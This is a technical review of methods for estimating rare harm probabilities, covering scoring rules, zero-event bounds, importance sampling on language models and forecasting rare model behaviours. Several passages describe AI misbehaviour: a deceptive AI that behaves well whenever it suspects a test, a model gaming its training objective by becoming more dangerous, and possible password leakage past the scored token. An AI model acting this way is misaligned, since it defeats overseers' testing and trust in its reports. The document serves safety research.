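Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. If an event has a probability of 1/10, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1/4, by 1/80. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten. Similarly, if the probability is 1/1000, a forecast of 0 scores better than one of 1/400. Jewson recommends the likelihood instead, which ranks forecasts in the same way as log loss. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the logarithmic score for rare events, because it is more sensitive to small probabilities and matches the cross-entropy loss used in training.

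Jewson's argument rests on intuition, as the article acknowledges, and that intuition assumes that low limits deserve more weight. A forecast of 0 leads to wrong decisions for limits between 0 and 0.1, while a forecast of 1/4 does so for limits between 0.1 and 0.25. The second range is wider, so the second forecast is worse if all limits matter equally. For a catastrophe, low limits matter more. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 0.001, and only the forecast of 1/4 leads to the right decision. Serafini and colleagues likewise suggest log loss for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

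There is also a principled argument for the Brier score. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, shows that it is the only scoring rule, up to a change of scale, with four desirable properties. One of them is *neutrality*, described by Bickel (2007) in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, which requires the same penalty for reporting q when the truth is p as for reporting p when the truth is q. This makes sense for judging two scientific theories without favouring either, but it is less appealing for harms. If the true probability of harm is 0.1 for action A and 0.0001 for action B, reporting 0.0001 for A raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, and so does reporting 0.1 for B. Log loss penalises missing the likelier harm more heavily, with an increase of 0.60 for the first mistake and 0.10 for the second.

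Bickel prefers the logarithmic score partly because, when there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score can rank a forecaster below a rival who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. This reason does not apply to yes/no events, because both scores rank forecasts of a single such event identically. Even with four outcomes, the choice of score made little difference in exams where 1,030 Stanford students assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers. The rankings of their total marks under the two scores had a correlation of 0.991. This is weak evidence about rare harms, because exam answers rarely have probabilities as low as one in 10,000.

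Switching to log loss does not make up for a lack of harmful cases, either. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.001 and 0.00033 for the probability of an earthquake in each of 10,000 regions, assuming that every region had the same true probability. The first forecast implies about 10 regions with earthquakes and the second about 3. The Brier score and log loss both clearly favoured the first forecast if more than 12 regions had earthquakes and the second if fewer than 2 did, but for most counts in between, neither score clearly favoured either forecast. In this setting, both scores depend on the data only through the number of regions with earthquakes. The two forecasts tie at an observed frequency of about 0.00067 under the Brier score and 0.00061 under log loss, and that difference is small compared with the random variation in so few events.

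## How much data a rare probability needs

No choice of loss can make up for harms that never appear in the data. Suppose an action has caused harm in k of n runs, and a developer fits a single probability q to the results. The average loss is

(k/n) L(q, 1) + (1 − k/n) L(q, 0),

which is also the expected loss of q when the true probability is k/n. Any strictly proper loss is therefore smallest at q = k/n. If none of the runs caused harm, the best fit is zero, whether the loss is squared error, log loss or something else. Action B, which causes harm with probability 0.0001, will go 1,000 runs without harm 90% of the time.

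Even when some harms do appear, the estimate improves slowly. If the runs are independent, k/n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the true probability:

√((1 − p)/(np)).

Reducing the relative standard error to 10% requires n = 100(1 − p)/p runs. This is 900 runs for action A, about a million for action B, and about 100 million for a harm with a probability of one in a million. When p is small, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of harms. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 harms, regardless of the number of harmless runs.

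*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for models that use inputs. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), is a constant plus a weighted sum of input features. When the event is rare, errors in the estimated constant and weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, not the square root of the number of cases.

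### After a clean record

A record without any harm still puts an upper limit on p. The chance of no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n is a 95% upper bound, known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

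Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing such a test. The chance rises to 59% for a model with a rate of 0.1%, and to 95% for one with a rate of 0.01%. Stricter limits soon require an impractical number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

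These figures assume independent trials. Kaur points out that test prompts often come in families written from the same template. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. If users send a kind of request that the test lacks, finding no harm in the test puts no upper bound on how often the model causes harm in use.

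The rule also does not cover the case where testers have found some failures and want to know the probability of a failure unlike any they have seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no useful bound on this probability can be fixed in advance, because there could be so many rare kinds of failure that testers have seen almost none of them. The paper's method instead updates a bound as results arrive, and testing can stop when the bound falls below a chosen limit.

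An upper bound can also mislead when used as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a blood test for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive. The probability that she had the disorder was about 2% if the false-positive rate was set at the rule-of-three bound, and 100% if it was set at the observed rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues combined the test's record with a prior distribution based on medical advice. This gave a false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a probability of about 5%, so the seemingly cautious bound had understated the baby's risk.

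But the answer then depends heavily on the prior. In another of their examples, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent. Priors that statisticians commonly consider uninformative gave 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

An action with a harm probability of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of causing no harm in 10,000 runs, and its record is then identical to that of a safe action. A theorem in Kania's *Coherent Risk from Finite Models* (2026) implies that any method of estimating a harm probability from 10,000 runs alone will, for some true value, be wrong by more than 0.00004 over a quarter of the time.

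### Borrowing from commoner events

A model that uses inputs can estimate a rare probability from less data by applying a pattern from some cases to others. Suppose a filter reduces the probability of harm from 10% to 0.1% for risky requests, and routine requests cause harm 0.1% of the time without the filter. If the filter also divides the probability by 100 for routine requests, they cause harm 0.001% of the time with it. Measuring the three more common probabilities with a relative error of 10% each takes about 200,000 cases. Assuming the filter has the same proportional effect on both kinds of request, those measurements give an estimate of the fourth probability with a relative error of about 17%. Measuring the fourth directly with the same accuracy would take about 3.3 million cases. However, the 200,000 cases cannot show whether the filter works equally well on routine requests, because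 none of them is a routine request with the filter on.

Breaking a harm into steps can save much more. If three steps must all happen, then

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2).

If each of the three factors is 1%, the probability of the harm is one in a million. Estimating the product to within 10% takes about 90,000 trials, 30,000 for each step, instead of 100 million complete runs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how high-risk industries use event trees, which map the possible sequences that follow an initial failure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps in a similar way and ask experts to estimate the probabilities, because there is little data on real harms.

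The factors for steps 2 and 3 must come from cases where the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a developer instead measures how often each step succeeds in ordinary sessions. Skilled attackers account for 1% of sessions and succeed at each step half the time, while everyone else succeeds about 0.5% of the time:

| | Success rate in ordinary sessions | Success rate after the earlier steps |
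|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Step 2 | 1% | 25% |
| Step 3 | 1% | 50% |
| Product | 0.0001% | 0.125% |

Anyone who completes step 1 is fairly likely to be a skilled attacker, so the later steps become much more probable. The true probability of harm is one in 800, which is 1,250 times the product of the separate rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example in which one hidden cause decides every step. Two steps that each succeed with probability r then both succeed with probability r, not r². The paper also cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that testing the parts of a system separately has no advantage over testing the whole when nothing is assumed about how the parts' failures depend on each other.

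Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to a test of whether AI agents could carry out a dangerous task. Phuong and colleagues had divided the task into four milestones and started an agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. All 40 attempts failed. These failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't confirm this assumption, and Højmark and colleagues have reported that estimates based on milestones can be too low.

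Multiplying upper bounds can cause the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. If three independent steps each fail in all 300 trials, their bounds are 1% each and multiply to one in a million. But if all three probabilities were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be only about one in 8,000, far below the 5% the rule allows.

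Proof can replace part of the testing. If a developer proves that a program never fails on 99.9% of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, then by the reasoning in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* about three million clean runs on the remaining 0.1% can replace three billion on all inputs. For language models, Wu and Hilton reduce the number of samples needed by sampling more often from inputs that make a rare output likelier and correcting for the oversampling, or by extrapolating from the model's internal values.

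### Training on extra harmful cases

Developers often rebalance their training data by repeating harmful cases (*oversampling*) or dropping harmless ones (*undersampling*). This changes the probability that the loss recovers. If rebalancing makes harmful cases w times as common relative to harmless ones, it multiplies the odds of harm by w for every input. The ideal report q then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

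Suppose the overall rate of harm is 0.0001, so there are 9,999 harmless cases for every harmful one. Harmful cases make up half of the training set when w = 9,999. For an input with p = 0.0001, the odds become 9,999 × 1/9,999 = 1, so the ideal report is 50%.

| True probability | Ideal report after rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

The order of the reports is still right, and solving for p recovers the true probabilities:

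p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

For q = 0.5, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4,999.5) = 0.0001. The correction subtracts ln w, about 9.2 here, from the logit.

Medical data show both the shift and the limits of the formula. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using three methods to balance the classes (*Tipping the Balance*, 2026). In one dataset, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, so balancing should have raised the logits by ln(88.9/11.1) = 2.08. The measured shifts in a logistic regression were between 2.10 and 2.17. For undiagnosed diabetes, the formula predicts a shift of 3.18, but the measured shifts ranged from 1.6 to 3.7 depending on the model and the method. Balancing almost never improved how well the models ranked patients by risk.

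One of the three methods, SMOTE, creates new cases by interpolating between similar real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) explains that the odds correction fails for SMOTE because the method changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. Liu instead recalibrated the models by fitting a curve from reports to outcomes on separate data. This reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between reports and observed frequencies, from 0.061 to 0.021. But according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), recalibration could not always repair the damage in simulations by Carriero and colleagues. The review also found that none of 71 empirical studies of such methods had reported a measure of calibration.

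Undersampling produced much larger errors in Liu's tests. In a dataset with 34 positive cases among 2,417, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small training set of about 50 cases, because another random sample of that size gave a similar error. But that sample was also balanced, so both errors could come from the lack of data, the shift in the odds, or both.

Dropping harmless cases can still make sense when storing or processing them is expensive. Wang proves that dropping them loses almost no information in logistic regression if the remaining harmless cases greatly outnumber the harmful ones. With 100 harmful cases in a million, a developer could keep 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000, and apply the correction with w = 100. Repeating harmful cases adds no information and can make the estimates less precise.

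The correction is exact for an ideal model. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) warns that it can fail when the model is too simple to match the true probabilities, because the best fit to the rebalanced data may differ from the best fit to the original data. Giving each remaining harmless case a weight of 100 in the loss would restore the original balance, but Wang finds that when the model is right, this makes the estimates noisier than the correction does.

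### Checking calibration near zero

Calibration checks have the same shortage of events. If 10,000 cases each have a reported probability of 0.0001 and the reports are right, the expected number of harms is one. There will be no harms 37% of the time, one harm 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

If exactly one harm occurs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The check would probably expose a tenfold underestimate, because a true rate of 0.001 would produce about ten harms, but it could not expose a tenfold overestimate. A true rate of 0.00001 would usually produce no harms, and that result is also common when the reported rate is correct.

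Summary measures of error can be small even when individual reports are far off. Liu computes the expected calibration error by dividing the reports into ten ranges of equal width, so every report below 0.1 falls into the same range. Suppose half of the cases have a true probability of 0.01 and the rest 0.0001, and a system reports 0.0001 for the first half and 0.01 for the second. The average report still equals the average true probability, so with unlimited data the calibration error would be zero. A system that reported zero for every case would have an error of only about 0.005.

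Pooling all the reports gives a more reliable check, but of a weaker property. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls this property average calibration, which means that the mean report equals the overall rate of the event. If the reports for a million cases are correct and add up to 100 expected harms, there is a 95% chance that between about 80 and 120 harms will occur. The check can therefore detect a large error in the overall level of risk, but not errors that cancel out across cases.

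## Estimates of language models' rare failures

When a harm is something a language model writes, a developer can estimate its probability without training a predictor. The developer can run the model as often as the budget allows and choose which inputs or answers to sample. Plain sampling can take 100 million runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, so several research groups have developed methods that need only a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of runs. These methods all require assumptions about failures that nobody has observed.

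### Sampling failures more often than they happen

*Importance sampling* draws from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the change. Let D(x) be the probability of x in normal use, where x is an input or an answer. Let S(x) be its probability under the distribution used for sampling, and let I(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P(failure) = Σ D(x) I(x) = Σ S(x) × [D(x)/S(x)] × I(x).

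The last sum is the average of I(x) × D(x)/S(x) over samples from S, so each failure counts in proportion to its probability under D.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and S produces it with probability 0.2. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 samples from S, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million samples to reach the same relative error.

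The estimate is right on average as long as S gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the model fails in two ways, each with probability 0.00005, and S produces the first 20% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. The second failure will be missing from 95% of batches of 500 samples, and the estimate will then be about 0.00005, half the true total. In the remaining batches, a single sample with a weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about ten times the true total. A developer who gets the low estimate cannot tell from the samples that a failure is missing. If S never produces the second failure, more samples will not help. Importance sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but a small sample is reliable only if S covers all the failures that contribute much to the total.

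### A benchmark with known answers

To compare estimation methods, Wu and Hilton needed rare events whose true probabilities they could measure. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output their most likely next token. A model "failed" when it output an arbitrary target token. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently.

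Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. For each model and distribution, they then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except for hexadecimal inputs in the two larger models, where they chose slightly over half as many. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Even a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once, on average, in that many random inputs.

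Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses the model's gradients to sample promising tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. The remaining two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the target token. The last and simplest method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

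| Average Itakura–Saito loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best on average at every size, and the normal curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton think the random walk did better on larger models because those models depend more on interactions between tokens. But even the random walk's loss of 1.48 equals that of a method that overstates every probability 11-fold or understates every one nearly fourfold. The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton calculated them after the adjustment mentioned earlier, which uses the true probabilities.

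### Estimates that need no failing example

Importance sampling has to find failures, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why the organisation, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants such methods. Its main worry is a deceptive AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might misjudge its situation so rarely that testers would never see it misbehave, but an estimate based on its internal structure could still pick up the small probability of a mistake. Even a very rough estimate could be enough, because a harmless system would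 be far less likely to take a complex catastrophic action by accident. Structural estimates might also help in training. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training on the failures that testers have found, whereas lowering a structural estimate might also remove failures that nobody has found.

The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. Suppose a separate internal feature causes each of the 20, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But the multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If one input in a billion activated all 20 together, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁹, or 10³¹ times the estimate.

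QLD relies on a similar assumption about its two parts, and Wu and Hilton found that this assumption was what limited its accuracy. Its accuracy improved with many more samples than the budget allowed, but levelled off below that of importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, and that it does not know how to build a detector that reliably catches catastrophic actions. Parulekar and Liu describe more recent progress by Wilson Wu and colleagues, whose calculations without sampling can be more efficient than random sampling, even for some rare events. Those results are for wide networks with random weights, which are much easier to analyse than trained language models.

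### Why the best method depends on the loss

Parulekar and Liu tested a new adaptation of *multilevel splitting* on the same benchmark. Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Their method scores each activation by the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. This margin is negative until the target ranks first. The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a threshold that about 40% of them pass. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and randomly perturbs the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the target token ranks first. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that passed, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

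The random moves follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution's tail is modelled. Parulekar and Liu showed this with 12 target tokens for hexadecimal inputs. When they assumed Gaussian tails, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. This fell to 8% with the heavier tails they usually use, and to zero with still heavier tails.

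They scored all the methods with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss, without adjusting the estimates first. They used a power of 1.5, which is nearly symmetric, and a power of 2, which is harsher on underestimates:

| Power and model | Splitting | QLD | Token-by-token importance sampling | Random-walk importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| 1.5, 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
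| 1.5, 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| 2, 1 layer | 670 | 8 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| 2, 2 layers | 20,500 | 2,000 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2, 4 layers | 4,500 | 860 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

Splitting has the lowest loss at a power of 1.5, although it is nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At a power of 2, QLD's loss is well below the others'. Importance sampling does badly throughout because it often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaced those zeros with positive numbers, which is largely why importance sampling looked so much better in their results.

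QLD mostly overestimates, while splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose one method always gives 100 times the true probability, and another is exactly right nine times out of ten but a thousand times too low on the tenth. Ignoring the small shift that keeps the loss finite at zero, the average losses are:

| Power | Always 100 times too high | Usually right, sometimes 1,000 times too low |
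|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 99 |

Both losses are strictly proper, so they disagree only about which mistakes are worse.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer QLD, because its overestimates provide a safety margin. But that margin is not dependable. At a power of 2, reporting certainty for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of only about 20, so QLD's average loss of 2,000 must come from severe underestimates. Most of that average comes from hexadecimal inputs. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long to run as QLD, and its lead at a power of 1.5 is less certain than it looks. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so even its "true" probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model.

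### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The benchmark uses random inputs and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. In ordinary use, a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a thousand harmless answers can still get a harmful one. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, the judge flagged the answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. False alarms by the judge could account for some of these increases.

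To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues drew answers from a modified version of each model that fails more often, and reweighted them with the importance-sampling formula. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they got estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

These checks cannot confirm much smaller probabilities. A harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears once, on average, in 10,000 ordinary samples, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. No such check supports the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one of Phi-4's prompts. The estimate could be accurate, or it could be wrong because the modified model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give. The method also requires access to the model's weights,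 and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare failures without a second model. They sample several answers from the original model at once and periodically shift computation towards partial answers whose internal activations suggest they are more likely to end in failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models. The method has little advantage for failures that the activations don't help predict. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses failures that develop over an agent's whole sequence of actions, which matter more for systems that act on their own.

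### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even with a perfect estimate for each tested prompt, we would not know how the model will respond to the prompts it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment. They start with the probability p that the model's answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, and aim to predict Q(n), the level of p that only one prompt in n reaches. This is roughly the highest p to expect among n prompts.

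They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the line gives one prompt in 100 a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then a p of at least 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one prompt in 10,000 and at least about 0.0004 for one in 100,000.

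Q(n) is a quantile of p across prompts, so an ordinary quantile loss could recover it with enough data. The developer does not have enough, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate along the straight line instead. They also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so they can combine the forecast with the test results to estimate the probability of at least one failure in n answers, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts.

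In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used prompts seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. For most of these they measured the probability of a fixed piece of text instead of judging whole answers, because that takes much less computation. They used up to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

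Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed text with their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. The estimates for a random 30% of the rewordings predicted well how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. But each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had some in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests.

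### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the sources of error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Part of the error is noise from fitting a line to only ten scores. With the usual fitting method, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues found fewer underestimates than overestimates. The rest depends on the model. If the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line assumes, the forecast will tend to be too low. It can also be much too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to that test set describes only the other prompts, whatever the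 fitting method.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset of conversations. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's typical forecast was worst, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These figures overstate the usual error because they come from each model's worst deployment size. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Within one family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

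Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures fit the line better. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. The model could also reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, for instance by raising its test scores until the forecast is high enough. When they trained on a fixed split without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore lets a prompt influence the training only when this would lower that prompt's risk.

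They tested this with a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. A few prompts contained optimised attacks, which were usually missing from the test set but present in deployment. Averaged over ten training runs, the forecast's squared error, measured in squared orders of magnitude, fell from 3.08 to 0.07, so the typical miss shrank from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. The factor by which the squared error fell in each run averaged about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was simply trained to leak less. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as simply training the agent to do better.

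On the toxic prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies after the initial training. Most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks, so they do not count the apparently very good results as evidence. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, in orders of magnitude, fell by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out of training.

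A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies in a harder version of the game with a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. A developer still needs large-scale testing, because training the model requires scoring many prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect this training to be most useful when a developer will later need many forecasts from small test sets.

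## What value functions and reward models report about harm

An agent that acts in many steps, such as a robot or a language model using tools, can cause harm at any of them. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards or costs, a *value function* estimates the total still to come from a given state. This total is the *return*. Developers usually discount it, so that a cost t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its size, for some γ between 0 and 1. If C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at each step, the value of state x is

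V(x) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … | x].

The expectation assumes that the agent keeps its current *policy*, or way of choosing actions.

A developer can train V with squared error on complete observed returns. The ideal output is then their conditional mean, as for any other outcome. A more common target is *bootstrapped*, meaning that it includes one of the system's own estimates. After a step that costs c and leads to state x′, the target is c + γV(x′), so training need not wait for the episode to end. The true value function satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which sets each state's value equal to the mean of its targets:

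V(x) = E[C + γV(X′) | x].

Both methods estimate a mean, so the ideal value is 0.1 whether the agent is about to take action A or B, although only B can lose 1,000.

### The probability of ever reaching harm

A different cost signal solves this problem. Suppose the cost is 1 when the agent first reaches a harmful state and 0 at every other step, with no discounting (γ = 1). The return is then 1 if the agent ever reaches a harmful state and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean return is the probability of reaching one. Only the first visit can count, because otherwise an agent that reached harmful states twice would have a return of 2. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing the safety of robots, handles this by treating the first failure as permanent.

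For example, take an agent with three possible states: working, harmed and finished. At each step, a working agent becomes harmed with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.009, and otherwise keeps working. If p is the probability that a working agent ever reaches harm, the Bellman equation is p = 0.001 + 0.99p, so p = 0.1. With discounting, the value is 0.001/(1 − 0.99γ):

| Discount factor γ | Value of the working state |
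|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.0092 |

Discounting has the same effect as assuming that, before each further step, the episode ends safely with probability 1 − γ. It therefore understates harms that take a long time to arrive. Action A and the slow task each have a 10% chance of harm, but A's harm is immediate, so A's value is 0.1 for every γ. At γ = 0.9, A looks about 11 times as dangerous as the slow task.

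Training without discounting creates two problems. If an agent runs forever and every step carries the same nonzero risk, the probability of eventual harm is 1, however small that risk is. If an agent stays in one safe state forever, the bootstrapped target for that state is its current estimate, so training never corrects a wrong starting value.

Counting only harms within a fixed number of steps avoids both problems. *RECREG* (2026), a method for preventing unsafe actions during training, assumes that if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at or above a chosen limit, the probability of reaching one within some finite number of steps is too. In the example, the probability of harm within n steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). This passes a limit of 0.05 at 69 steps, but it only approaches 0.1 without reaching it, so the assumption fails for a limit of 0.1.

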